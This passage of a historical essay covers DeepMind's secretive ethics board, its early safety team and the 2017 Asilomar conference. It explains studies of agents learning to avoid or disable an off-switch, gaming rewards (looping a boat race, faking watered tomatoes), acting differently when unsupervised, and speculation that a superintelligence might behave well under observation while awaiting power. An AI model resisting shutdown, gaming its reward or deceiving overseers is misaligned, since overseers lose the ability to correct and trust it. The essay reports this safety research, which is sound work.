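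The damage to DeepMind was slow to appear. Mallaby told his audience that DeepMind's people were "super chill" about OpenAI. They were a little worried about losing Sutskever to it and tried hard to keep him, but they believed they were far ahead and stayed fairly relaxed until ChatGPT came out. But Hassabis had lost his chance of persuading the other people who feared AGI to rely on his laboratory.

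### "Progressing very well"

The public did not know about this. In January 2016, at a DeepMind press conference announcing that AlphaGo had beaten a strong professional at Go, The Guardian asked Hassabis whether he would release any information about the ethics board. "We have convened our ethics board, that's progressing very well," he said. He said that the board was internal and discussed confidential matters, and that its purpose for now was to educate its members. Nothing major enough to announce had happened yet, he added, but DeepMind might say more in future.

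It was true that the board had convened, but Hassabis's phrase "progressing very well" is much harder to defend if he meant the SpaceX board. That board had met once, five months earlier, and had since lost two members to a rival. Metz and colleagues and Isaacson agree that it never met again. Hassabis may have hoped to rebuild it, or he may have been talking about a different body.

Hassabis told another interviewer that DeepMind's internal board consisted of philosophers, lawyers and businesspeople, and that he would probably release their names "shortly". A year after the press conference, he had not released them. *The Guardian* reported in January 2017 that it had asked DeepMind and Google about the board several times since the sale and had received only one answer on the record, in January 2016. DeepMind would not name the members, say what they discussed or confirm that the board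 had officially met, although Hassabis had already said he had convened it.

A spokesperson said that DeepMind needed "independent third-party experts from outside the field of AI" and that bringing them up to date took a lot of time. It sounds as though DeepMind was still looking for members, and the description doesn't fit Musk or Hoffman very well.

Bostrom defended the silence. He said the board was supposed to deal with long-term issues, so it was more important to do it well than quickly. He could not think of another small group that had sold itself to a large company and set up a mechanism to make the buyer use its inventions safely. He had a point about speed, since AGI was not about to appear in 2017, but the slow pace does not explain the secrecy. A company can keep a board's discussions private and still publish its members' names and meeting dates. If DeepMind had done so, journalists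 could have asked why the board had stopped meeting and why two of its members were funding a competitor.

### One board or several

The sources use similar names for what may have been different bodies. Hodson calls the panel under the Review Agreement the "Ethics Board". In 2014, 9to5Google described an ethics board "inside Google", and Android Authority reported that Hassabis had made an "internal ethics committee" at Google a condition of the sale.

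| Body | Known members | Reported role | Known meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX gathering, 2015 | Musk, Hoffman, Ord, Google's leaders, DeepMind's founders | To make sure the technology did no harm | One |
| Panel under the Review Agreement | DeepMind's three founders, according to Hodson | Control of DeepMind's AGI | None reported |
| Internal board, as Hassabis described it in 2016 | None named | To educate its members, for the time being | At least one, by his account |
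| Health board, 2016 | Horton, O'Donoghue and others | To review DeepMind's health projects | First met in June 2016 |

The health board was certainly separate. The other three could be one body at different stages, since all three go back to the founders' demands during the sale. Metz and colleagues treat the SpaceX gathering as the first meeting of the board that the founders had insisted on, and Hassabis presumably meant the same board five months later. His description does not quite fit, because no account mentions a lawyer at SpaceX, but the published guest lists are incomplete.

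The panel under the Review Agreement is harder to match with the meeting at SpaceX. If the same people made up both, Musk had a say over Google's most valuable future technology while he was setting up a rival, and neither he nor Google seems ever to have mentioned it. He would probably not have dismissed the council as he did if it had given him that legal right. More likely, the guests at SpaceX were advisers, and the contract gave its powers to a smaller panel that would have nothing to control until AGI existed. This is a guess, because neither the contract nor the board's rules are public.

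DeepMind also joined Facebook, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft in founding the Partnership on AI, an industry group. Hassabis had talked of convening an external board that several companies would share, and the Partnership may have grown out of that idea. Suleyman, its interim co-chair, said it would complement, not replace, DeepMind's internal board.

### Looking for a decision

There is no record of the safety board changing anything DeepMind did. The founders told the board they were pushing ahead, and they continued to do so. In January 2016, Hassabis said the board was still educating its members and had done nothing major, which makes an earlier secret decision unlikely.

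As far as anyone has reported, the board's members had no power to enforce decisions. Page, Brin and Schmidt could have given DeepMind orders, but they could do that as its owners, without a board. The outsiders could only argue or leave. The meeting did harm DeepMind, because Hassabis revealed his plans to men who then backed a competitor. That harm was an accident, not a sacrifice he had agreed to make for safety, and it made nobody safer.

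Because the board worked in secret, the lack of any recorded decision is weaker evidence than it would be for a public body. Members may have given advice privately, and a worried question from Ord or Musk could have influenced one of the founders without leaving a record. Still, DeepMind had good reason to mention any success. When *The Guardian* asked in 2017 what had become of the board, DeepMind declined to comment, though it could have answered with a single example of an experiment the board had delayed or a project it had altered.

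## Safety research inside DeepMind

DeepMind was much more open about its safety research than about its board. By January 2017, a few of its scientists were studying how to keep humans in control of learning programs and publishing their work.

### How the team formed

Legg had found it very hard to hire anyone for this work. In 2023 he told Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that the first recruit, who had already published on AGI safety, joined in "2013 or so". The recruit agreed to work on safety only part-time, because he worried that giving up his other research would damage his career. Legg also said that DeepMind "always had an AGI safety group", but in the early years the group can hardly have been more than Legg and one part-time colleague.

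A recognisable team appeared around the end of 2016. Business Insider reported that Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega had joined DeepMind's "AI safety group", but could not establish when the group had formed. The article probably dates from about then, because Leike moved to OpenAI in early 2021 after four years at DeepMind (Filan, 2023, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*). Leike said the team was "very small" when he applied and that DeepMind was still building it up (Wiblin and Harris, 2018, *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*). All three founders interviewed him, which suggests they cared about the appointment.

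Two of these recruits came from the risk community's institutes, Krakovna from the Future of Life Institute and Leike from Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, where he had spent about six months and kept a position. Ortega had a doctorate in machine learning from Cambridge. Leike also belonged to the circle around his doctoral supervisor, Marcus Hutter, who had devised AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal learning agent that no real computer could run. Legg had used Hutter's ideas in his thesis, and MC-AIXI, the program Legg described in his 2009 lecture, is a simplified version of AIXI that a computer can run. People trained in this theory were used to asking what an ideal agent would do, including how it would respond to an off-switch.

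Neither Leike nor Business Insider names a head of the team. Legg is the most likely candidate, since he spoke of the early hiring as his own problem and co-wrote the team's two best-known papers from 2017. Leike gave no headcount, but he told Wiblin and Harris that there were not "that many people yet" and that the shortage was of people, not money, because few researchers with a doctorate in machine learning wanted to work on safety. The best evidence of the team's size is a paper from November 2017 with eight authors, all at DeepMind. DeepMind had about 500 staff in the middle of that year, so the eight were less than 2% of the staff. The team's true share could be somewhat higher, since some members may not have worked on that paper, or lower, since Legg had other duties and another author also had a post at an Australian university.

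### Training by reward

Most of the team's work concerned reinforcement learning, the method behind DeepMind's Atari program. In this method, a program called an agent starts in some situation, or state. It takes an action, receives a number called a reward and arrives in a new state. Over many attempts it adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to collect as much reward as possible. In an Atari game the reward is the score.

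A reward now usually counts for more than the same reward later. Researchers express this with a discount factor, written γ (gamma), between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.5, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 2.

The agent learns what people want only from the reward. If they leave something out of the reward or change it by accident, the agent will learn the wrong thing very efficiently.

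### The off-switch

In 2016, Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's institute studied one such accident, in which an agent learns to avoid being stopped. Newspapers described their work as Google's "big red button" for stopping dangerous AI, but installing a button is easier than training an agent that doesn't learn to avoid it.

*Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, gives the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a person has to switch it off and bring it inside. Ignoring the trip out, this lowers the average reward for carrying boxes to about 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors and sort. The people only wanted to keep it dry, but their interruptions have become part of the task it learns from.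 A more capable robot might learn to disable its off switch.

Their solution starts with the way the interruption happens. The operator does not change the robot's surroundings or its reward. He overrides its choice of action, so that in the training record the robot appears to have chosen to stop. The policy it follows is then a mixture:

*chance of an action = θ × I × (its chance under the interruption policy) + (1 − θ × I) × (its chance under the agent's own policy)*

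The interruption policy might be "stand still" or "step back from the cliff". *I* is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the situation, and it might be 1 when the operator has pressed the button. The factor θ (theta) limits how often the override takes effect. It starts below 1, because an agent that people always stop at the same place would never learn what lies beyond it, and rises towards 1 during training.

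Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if its own policy still becomes as good as the best policy for a world without interruptions, however and whenever people interrupt it. This has to hold for some schedule on which θ, the probability that an interruption takes effect, rises to 1. The agent should learn to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, and so have no reason to avoid or seek interruption.

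Whether an agent passes depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that both keep a table of Q-values, each an estimate of the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state. After every step they move the estimate a little towards a target:

- Q-learning: *reward + γ × the highest Q-value available in the next state*
- Sarsa: *reward + γ × the Q-value of the action the agent actually takes next*

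If an operator forces the agent to stop in the next state, the interruption doesn't affect Q-learning's update, because its target uses the best available action regardless of what the agent did. Sarsa's target uses the action actually taken, so the interruption lowers its value estimates for the actions that led there.

Orseau and Armstrong show the effect with two states and a discount factor γ of 0.5. In the first state, the agent can stay for a reward of 0.9 or move to the second for a reward of 1. In the second, it can get a reward of 1 again, but if the operator interrupts, it has to take an action with a reward of 0. Suppose the operator interrupts half the time.

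- With no interruptions, moving on is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2.
- Staying in the first room for ever is worth 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 1.8.
- With the interruptions, moving on is worth at most 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.75. This consists of the first reward, an even chance of the second, and everything after that as if the operator never interrupted again.

Sarsa values moving on at 1.75 and staying at 1.8, so it learns to stay in the first room, where nobody interrupts it. Q-learning still values moving on at 2, so it goes to the second room and accepts the interruptions. The programmer can fix Sarsa with a small change. After an interruption, the programmer updates its table using an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the operator forced on it.

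The result also bears on the fear that a superintelligent machine would resist being switched off. Orseau and Armstrong modified an ideal agent of the kind Hutter's school studies so that it too was safely interruptible. Such an agent learns to behave optimally in any predictable world a computer could simulate, so great ability does not by itself make an agent resist the off-switch. But a designer had to modify the agent, and the proof assumes that people have already given it the correct reward.

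The results in "Safely Interruptible Agents" have other limits. The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa require that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out worlds where a mistake is permanent. The button also has to fail sometimes. On the schedule used for the ideal agent, the probability θ that a press works would be about 0.93 after a million steps, so roughly one press in 14 would do nothing, though an operator who kept pressing would soon succeed. Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether every algorithm could be repaired as easily as Sarsa, and they were unsure about policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly. Developers have since mostly used methods of this kind to train language models by reward.

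The risk community was delighted with the paper. The Future of Humanity Institute (2016) publicised the research as Oxford academics "teaming up with DeepMind". MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, where Armstrong was also a research associate, announced it in *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016). Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, called it "groundbreaking" and classed the problem as one part of corrigibility. Of DeepMind's work in these years, this paper drew most directly on the risk community, which supplied half of its authors and much of its research question.

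The question of how to interrupt an agent has stayed more relevant than Orseau and Armstrong's proof. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), on large groups of AI agents, cites them in a proposal for standard ways to stop an agent. Stopping one agent is no longer enough, because it may have handed parts of its job to others, which overseers would also have to track. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes interruptibility a principle for AI agents and recommends shutdown mechanisms that work outside the agent's own reasoning, but it warns that a capable enough agent may still resist shutdown.

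Developers also face a more ordinary failure, in which an agent ignores a clear order to stop, perhaps because a deadline is near or the job is almost done. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that generates safety tests for agents built on language models, has a category for this called "interruption failure", and one of its test settings is warehouse transport. Orseau and Armstrong's theorem does not cover this failure. Their robot learned to avoid interruptions over many days of rain, whereas an agent that fails these tests has ignored an instruction.

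### Learning what people want

Orseau and Armstrong assumed a correct reward, but writing one is often hard for tasks such as scrambling an egg or cleaning a table. In June 2017, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) described a way to learn the reward from people's judgements. Its six authors included Legg, as well as Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI.

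Their system ran three processes at the same time:

1. An agent acts in a game or a simulated robot's body, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains it to earn as much predicted reward as possible.
2. A person watches pairs of video clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared.
3. A neural network, the reward predictor, learns to assign rewards that fit the person's choices, and these become the agent's rewards in the first process.

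The predictor needs a rule to connect rewards with choices. Christiano and colleagues add up the predicted rewards over each clip to get two totals, *R*₁ and *R*₂, and set

*probability that the person prefers clip 1 = e^R₁ ÷ (e^R₁ + e^R₂)*

where *e* is about 2.718. If the totals are equal the probability is 50%. If clip 1 is ahead by one point it is about 73%, and by two points about 88%. Chess ratings work in a similar way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the odds that one beats the other. When the person picks the clip that the predictor scored lower, training shifts the rewards to make that choice more likely next time. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since even a careful person sometimes presses the wrong key.

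The method needed human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's activity. On simulated robot tasks, training on 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward, which the experimenters knew but hid from the agent. Atari games took 5,500 comparisons, or about five hours of work, and the results were mixed. The agent did well at the racing game *Enduro* because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car, but it never got beyond the first level of *Qbert*, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $36 in labour, at the American minimum wage, and $25 in computing.

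The researchers also taught behaviour for which no reward existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. The researchers gave this feedback themselves, so the result is weaker evidence than the other tasks that people unfamiliar with the system could teach it new behaviour.

The predictor could also fail badly when people gave all their feedback at the start, because the agent later reached situations that weren't in the predictor's training data. In *Pong* the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same rally indefinitely. Leike told Wiblin and Harris that neural networks are bad at recognising unfamiliar situations, so the predictor kept assigning rewards with full confidence. The remedy was to keep asking people for feedback throughout training. That works if people can tell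 good behaviour from bad in a two-second clip, but it is less reassuring for a machine that does things its makers don't understand.

Christiano and colleagues presented the work as a response to worries about misaligned machines and cited Bostrom. The method also let machines do things they could not do before. Leike said that in the short term it was "just useful to solve new problems", and that its longer-term purpose was to work out what objective an AGI should have. Both descriptions are fair, and a company with no concern about existential risk would still want the method.

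This line of work did more for the industry than anything else the team produced. DeepMind continued it in a research agenda, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). OpenAI applied it to language models, and the reference list of *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023) shows the progression from Atari games to text summaries to models that follow instructions. ChatGPT came out of this work, so DeepMind's safety team had helped develop part of the method behind the product that ended DeepMind's lead. By then Leike had moved to OpenAI, where he became co-head of a team working on how to control superintelligent systems.

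Legg told Patel that training a model on feedback shifts its first reactions but amounts to "poking it in a whole lot of points" and is unlikely to be robust. He would rather have a system reason through its options and let people check the reasoning. In December 2025, Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, discussed with Wiblin why the success of current methods is not strong evidence that they will work on machines that surpass people. Shah thinks researchers can already work step by step on how to supervise such machines.

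### Games with a hidden score

The team's other main paper of 2017, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al.), presented eight small games as safety tests, each played on a grid of at most ten by ten squares. The agent sees a reward, as usual, but the researchers also keep a second score, the performance function, which measures what they really want and which the agent never sees.

In four of the games, the reward matches the hidden score, and the agent only has to cope with some difficulty, such as a board that changes after training. Leike and colleagues call these robustness problems. In the other four, which they call specification problems, the two differ, as they would if someone had left something out of the reward.

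The off-switch game is a board version of the warehouse problem. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses a point for every step. The direct route runs through a square where, half the time, an interruption holds the agent in place until the game ends after 100 steps. A longer route passes a button that disables the interruption. Suppose the direct route takes 10 steps and the longer one takes 14 (these numbers are invented). An agent on the direct route scores 40 or −100, an average of −30, while an agent that presses the button always scores 36. Pressing the button therefore earns more visible reward on average. The hidden score counts only the games without an interruption, so the direct route scores higher on it, 40 to 36.

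The boat race has a badly written reward. The designers want the agent to sail clockwise round a small track, and it gets 3 points whenever it enters an arrow square in the right direction. But it can earn just as much by stepping back and forth over one arrow. The hidden score measures progress round the track, and an agent that does this makes none.

Leike and colleagues tried two recent algorithms, Rainbow and A2C, training each for a million steps. Rainbow is a descendant of Q-learning, and A2C is a policy-search method that Christiano and colleagues had used for Atari games.

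| Game | What the designers wanted | A2C | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-switch | Leave the button alone | Learned to press it | Ignored it |
| Boat race | Sail round the track | Went back and forth | Went back and forth |

The off-switch result supports Orseau and Armstrong's theory, although Rainbow passed only after a small change to how its program recorded an interrupted move. A2C failed, at least in its ordinary form, which bears on the question Orseau and Armstrong had left open. In the other specification games, both algorithms scored well on the visible reward and badly on the hidden one. When the researchers moved a bridge over a lava lake by one square after training, some agents ran into the lava.

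These results did not surprise Leike and colleagues, who said that nobody had designed the algorithms to deal with such problems. They defended judging an agent by a score it can't see, arguing that people in the real world seldom manage to write down everything they care about. They also acknowledged that the games could reveal safety problems but couldn't prove that there were none. On its undated page *We want AI to benefit the world, so we must be thoughtful*, DeepMind says it wants future systems to be "proven to be safe", a much higher standard than the games could establish.

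The risk community also contributed to the games. Researchers at Yudkowsky's institute helped design one that tests whether an agent behaves the same when its supervisor is absent. Toby Ord, a member of the safety board, suggested another in which an agent has to water tomatoes but can put a bucket over its head that makes them all look watered. His suggestion is the only specific contribution to DeepMind's work that can be traced to an outside member of the board.

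Leike and colleagues hoped that others would build larger and more realistic versions of their tests, so that developers could monitor their agents constantly. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* is close to what they had in mind, though its agents handle tasks such as dispensing medicine, and a program writes the scenarios. Developers now have many such tests, which have the same limitation.

### Partnerships and ethicists

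DeepMind also set up or joined bodies to deal with the public side of AI. One was the Partnership on AI, an industry group it co-founded in 2016 to discuss good practice. The group had no authority over its members, which were competing to build the same technology, so it could spread good ideas that were easy to adopt but could not stop a member from doing something profitable.

In October 2017 DeepMind launched a research unit, DeepMind Ethics & Society, with Bostrom among its outside advisers. DeepMind describes it as a team of ethicists and policy researchers who work closely with its AI researchers to understand the effects of new technology on society and "find ways to reduce risk". Bostrom's appointment gave the best-known theorist of superintelligence an official connection with the laboratory, but he could only advise and, like the guests at SpaceX, had no power to enforce anything.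 Unlike the safety board, the unit was public, so outsiders knew whom to ask.

### Whether any project changed

Safety research probably had little effect on AlphaGo, DeepMind's most famous project in these years. AlphaGo won its match in Seoul in March 2016, almost three months before Orseau and Armstrong's paper came out and before most of the safety team had arrived. Leike told Wiblin and Harris that most of the work on AlphaGo had happened before he joined.

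AlphaGo also gave safety researchers little to object to. Christiano and colleagues cite it as an example of a task with a well-specified reward, since a player either wins at Go or doesn't. The program could only place stones. The risk community worried about what the same methods might later do in the world, and acting on that worry would have meant slowing work on those methods.

Nobody on the team seems to have wanted to separate safety work from capability research. Leike thought that people worried too much about contributing to capability research, and told newcomers to concentrate on building their skills. "There's not AI and AI safety," he said, because both were questions about machine learning. He disliked the term "AI safety" because it implied that other AI research was unsafe. By this time many of his colleagues were excited about StarCraft, a war game far more complicated than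 Go, and DeepMind had released software so that outsiders could work on it too. Legg co-wrote papers on making reinforcement learning faster as well as papers on safety.

There is a good argument for doing safety research inside a company like DeepMind. Researchers who understand the latest systems are more likely to find out how they fail, and colleagues will listen to a safety team that can also write good code. But Leike and colleagues gave a reason for caution. A robustness problem stops an agent from earning its reward, so anyone who wants a capable agent has an incentive to fix it. Nothing in the agent's training pushes it to correct a faulty reward, so they concluded that specification problems like this should probably come first. Companies also have an incentive to fix problems that hurt them, so the clearest sign of the risk community's influence is work on problems that had not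 yet caused DeepMind any trouble. Safe interruptibility was one such problem in 2016, when DeepMind's agents mostly played games and no one needed to fear that they would disable an off switch.

DeepMind's staff bill for 2017 works out at about £400,000 for each of its 500 or so employees. At that rate, the eight people who worked on safety would have cost about £3 million, more than the Future of Life Institute's grants paid out in an average year. The real figure could be quite different, since not all eight worked on safety full-time. Even so, DeepMind was probably one of the largest funders of AI safety research in the world, though it spent a very small part of its budget on it.

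In 2023 Patel asked Legg whether DeepMind had done more for safety or for capabilities. Legg said it was hard to judge. He pointed to the hiring and the published papers, and thought that DeepMind, as the first AGI company, had lent safety research some credibility. He didn't mention a project that the safety team had stopped, delayed or redesigned, though the question gave him an obvious opportunity. "I think we have accelerated capabilities," he said, though he thought much of it would have happened before long anyway. Patel also asked whether laboratories should fix in advance the level of ability at which they would pause until they had passed certain safety tests. Legg thought that sensible. He said DeepMind had been considering something similar, but it was "quite a hard thing to do" to put it in concrete terms.

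## The Asilomar conference, January 2017

Several members of DeepMind's new safety team attended the Future of Life Institute's second conference on AI, held in January 2017 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast at Pacific Grove. About 150 people came, according to IIIM (2017), an Icelandic research institute whose director was one of them. Musk, Tallinn and Open Philanthropy helped to pay for it. The event began with a two-day workshop for researchers the Future of Life Institute had funded with Musk's money, and the main conference ran from 5 to 8 January.

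Geneticists had met in the same place in 1975 to discuss whether their work would harm the world, and had agreed to pause some experiments. The AI researchers had a recent shock to discuss, AlphaGo's defeat of the Go champion Lee Sedol ten months earlier.

The blogger Scott Alexander attended, and in *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) he called the event partly a "coming-out party" for safety research. One popular talk was about a young researcher who hid his interest in the subject from his professor, then learned that the professor was hiding the same interest from everyone else. Legg had met this fear of showing interest in safety when he tried to hire safety researchers, so a conference that made the subject respectable was useful to DeepMind.

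DeepMind's founders did less of the organising than they had for Puerto Rico. None of them was among the seven members of the scientific committee this time, according to the programme in the institute's *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017). All three attended, as did Krakovna, Leike, Ortega and Orseau. The guest list also included Altman, Sutskever and others from OpenAI, and everyone named as attending the safety board's meeting at SpaceX except Brin. Hassabis talked privately with Hoffman and Page during the conference and left early.

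The organisers again asked for discretion, under an agreement they called a "FrieNDA", and posted videos only if the speakers approved. Hassabis let them post his talk and both of his panels, but there is no video of Legg's talk. The videos of Hassabis are a rare public record of him discussing superintelligence with the people most worried about it.

### Nine people on a stage

On Saturday 7 January the organisers split Hassabis and Legg between the morning and afternoon sessions, as in Puerto Rico, but Hassabis also joined the afternoon's main panel, "Superintelligence: Science or Fiction?" Tegmark chaired it. The other panellists were Musk, Bostrom, Russell, Tallinn, Selman, the futurist Ray Kurzweil, the philosopher David Chalmers and the writer Sam Harris. Pepping (2017), in *AI SUPERINTELLIGENCE*, lists their topics in order as a round of quick answers, the timescale, how to slow things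 down, the risks and how to reduce them, and the possible benefits.

Tegmark first asked whether superintelligence was possible and whether it would happen. Hassabis said yes to both, as did nearly everyone. Musk said "No" and got a laugh because the audience knew how worried he was (Metz, 2018, *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*). Bostrom said it would "probably" happen.

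The panellists disagreed about how quickly superintelligence would follow human-level AI. Musk thought a machine as smart as the most inventive human might need only "a matter of days" to surpass all of humanity combined, according to Marketing AI Institute's *What Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom and Demis Hassabis Think*. Several others expected it to take years. Selman thought machines would pass people in some abilities well before others, in which case there might be no single moment to prepare for. That article doesn't attribute an estimate to Hassabis. Trustless Computing Association's *AI leaders agree on urgent need for global governance and oversight* claims that all the panellists thought superintelligence might be only years or a decade away, but this probably confuses how soon superintelligence would arrive with how soon it would follow human-level AI. Hassabis had been telling the public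 that human-level AI was decades away, and someone who believed that could still expect superintelligence to follow within a few years.

Harris said that people find it consoling to hear that the danger is 50 or 100 years away, but that they are assuming they know how long it takes to build such a machine safely.

The same association published a rough partial transcript containing Hassabis's most specific proposal. He said that the most capable developers should agree on safety procedures, or perhaps on verifying their systems even if this took three years. Bostrom thought it would be very hard to change the overall speed of progress because so many forces were driving it. He wanted the leading developer to be far enough ahead to go slowly for a few months at the end.

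These two proposals require different things of competitors. A laboratory with a six-month lead could spend three or four months on checks without its rivals' agreement, as Bostrom suggested. If the checks took three years, its rivals would catch up after six months and have to hold back for another two and a half years. To complete the checks alone, the laboratory would need a three-year lead, which is a lot to expect in a field where researchers publish their methods and change jobs. By Hassabis's figure, then, the single-laboratory plan could hardly work without an agreement. He had not said anything so definite about restraint between competitors in his essay for Edge or in his interviews.

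It is also unclear what the laboratories would do during the three years. Speakers at Asilomar repeatedly raised the problem that nobody can read a neural network's reasons from the numbers inside it. Even for AlphaGo, which only played a board game, DeepMind employed a Go master to help explain the program's decisions to its programmers. A superintelligent machine might behave well under observation because it was waiting for more power, and three years of observation might not reveal this.

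On Tegmark's panel, Hassabis named coordination as the main challenge to work on now. He wanted to avoid a "harmful race to the finish" in which developers cut safety work because it doesn't make their systems more capable and may even hold them back. He expected global coordination to be hard, especially once governments were involved. He also said people had not thought enough about how many such systems there should be and who would set their goals. Alexander described the same race in his notes, writing that if two teams are equally close to superintelligence and the first to get there gains a huge advantage, both will probably skip the safety tests.

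On the panel, Hassabis sounds much closer to the risk community than when he complained about a "general meme of fearfulness". But in 2018 he still told Metz that Musk's views were extreme, and he thought the same of the views of Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, who had called Musk irresponsible. Hassabis said that researchers should use "the downtime, when things are calm" to prepare for the decades ahead. In February 2025, long after that calm had ended, he made nearly the same request as eight years before, telling Axios (2025) that economists, philosophers and social scientists needed to spend more time on what the world should be like after AGI.

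### Musk, Bostrom and Russell

Musk's main fear was that a few people would control superintelligence. His emails from 2016 show the same fear about DeepMind. He told the audience that such a group could become dictators, and that the future would be good if anyone who wanted AI could have it. Big Think reports that he quoted the historian Lord Acton on freedom as the distribution of power. He also wanted to connect human brains directly to computers so that people could keep up with AI.

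Musk's answer makes Hassabis's harder to carry out, because if anyone can have superintelligence, far more people have to be persuaded to wait three years. Bostrom, by contrast, could see the final stage going slowly only if there was a single project that could stop and think, and he wondered aloud whether this was a reason for a world in which AI was "restricted and unified". That would prevent a race but create the concentration of power that Musk feared. Hassabis's proposal is between the two, since it keeps several laboratories but has them agree to wait. Musk also suggested that regulators could enforce restraint. He called them a "buzzkill" but said that AI was a public risk and should be regulated, as aircraft, cars and drugs are.

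Russell answered yes in the opening round, but his distinctive contribution was technical. He spoke twice, once at the workshop on how machines could learn human values. His line of work starts from the idea that a machine should treat its reward as imperfect evidence of what people want, rather than a complete statement of it. Because such a machine is uncertain about people's goals, it has a reason to let a person switch it off, since that person may have information about those goals that it lacks. Orseau and Armstrong had dealt with the off-switch differently, by changing how an agent learns from interruptions.

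According to Alexander, the technical people thought this was possible, but only by rebuilding reinforcement learning from the ground up. That would have been a major change for DeepMind, which had built its best-known programs on reinforcement learning. The method of learning from human preferences that DeepMind and OpenAI researchers published that June was only a partial solution, because the agent still pursued the predicted reward between corrections.

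### Writing the principles

The conference's main product was the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of 23 statements. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers arrived at them. They collected opinions from published reports on AI, reduced these to a draft list and surveyed the participants before the conference. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the revised list and produced new principles and competing versions of old ones. The organisers then surveyed everyone and kept only the versions that at least 90% supported.

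Some participants rolled their eyes at the exercise and others took it very seriously. A Harvard philosopher calmly guided Alexander's table through the arguments, but Alexander's girlfriend told him that other tables "did everything short of come to blows".

The 90% rule partly explains why the principles were so mild. If all 150 or so participants answered, 16 objections would have removed any principle. Google, DeepMind, OpenAI, Facebook, Microsoft and IBM all had people there, and a principle that imposed real costs on companies might have drawn that many objections. The institute published the threshold but not the individual votes, so there is no way to tell whether DeepMind's people opposed anything.

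Over 1,500 people had signed the Asilomar AI Principles by the end of January, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017). The total is now 5,720, including 1,797 AI or robotics researchers. Hassabis signed, as did other laboratory leaders and LeCun, who doubts that AI poses an existential risk. They signed as individuals, so their signatures did not commit DeepMind or Google to anything.

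### What DeepMind would have had to do

Under the Race Avoidance principle in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), teams that develop AI should actively cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety standards. DeepMind could cite the Partnership on AI and, a few months later, its joint paper with OpenAI as cooperation, but neither concerned a standard that a laboratory could fail to meet, because the industry had none. To comply in earnest, DeepMind would have had to agree with OpenAI and Facebook on tests that a powerful system must pass, and probably let them see the results. Hassabis had reason to be wary of that after the safety board's meeting at SpaceX.

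Capability Caution is the principle that people should avoid strong assumptions about how capable AI can become. DeepMind's founders could accept this easily, since they had started the company because they believed machines could match people at everything, but it was harder for sceptics. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed but said the principle bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He was more worried about job losses and about terrorists using AI. The principle gives no timeline, though, so Weld was objecting more to the views associated with it than to its content. Roman Yampolskiy, of the University of Louisville, defended it by comparison with cryptography, where designers prepare for the worst case and lose little if it never comes.

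Under another principle, AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could quickly increase their quality or numbers "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". It is hard to say whether DeepMind had such a system in 2017. AlphaGo became stronger by playing against itself, but it could not rewrite the learning method its engineers had given it, so most researchers would probably say it didn't count. To follow the principle, DeepMind would have needed to decide beforehand which projects did count, what the measures were, and who could stop a project that failed them. Legg still found such limits hard to define in 2023.

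The most demanding principle, though less famous, requires planning and effort "commensurate with their expected impact" for the risks of AI, especially existential ones. Expected impact is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. For someone who thought AGI had a 1% chance of killing everyone (an invented figure), the expected toll in 2017 would have been 75 million deaths, or 1% of about 7.5 billion people. DeepMind's safety team looks like a small response to that. DeepMind could fairly have replied in 2017 that it was short of qualified recruits, not money, but a laboratory short of safety researchers can also slow down its other projects until it finds some, and the principle's wording would support this.

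Under several of the principles, AI should help as many people as possible, the wealth it creates should be shared widely, and people should develop superintelligence only for all of humanity "rather than one state or organization". DeepMind could satisfy the first by publishing papers and working with hospitals. Sharing the wealth was up to Alphabet's shareholders, and Google's leaders had already dismissed Suleyman's talk about giving some of it away. The last would have required a different kind of company, because DeepMind belonged to one organisation. Even the Review Agreement, as Hodson describes it, put AGI under a panel that included DeepMind's founders. To meet the principle, the founders would have had to give outsiders power over AGI and publish the terms.

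### "Generic platitudes"

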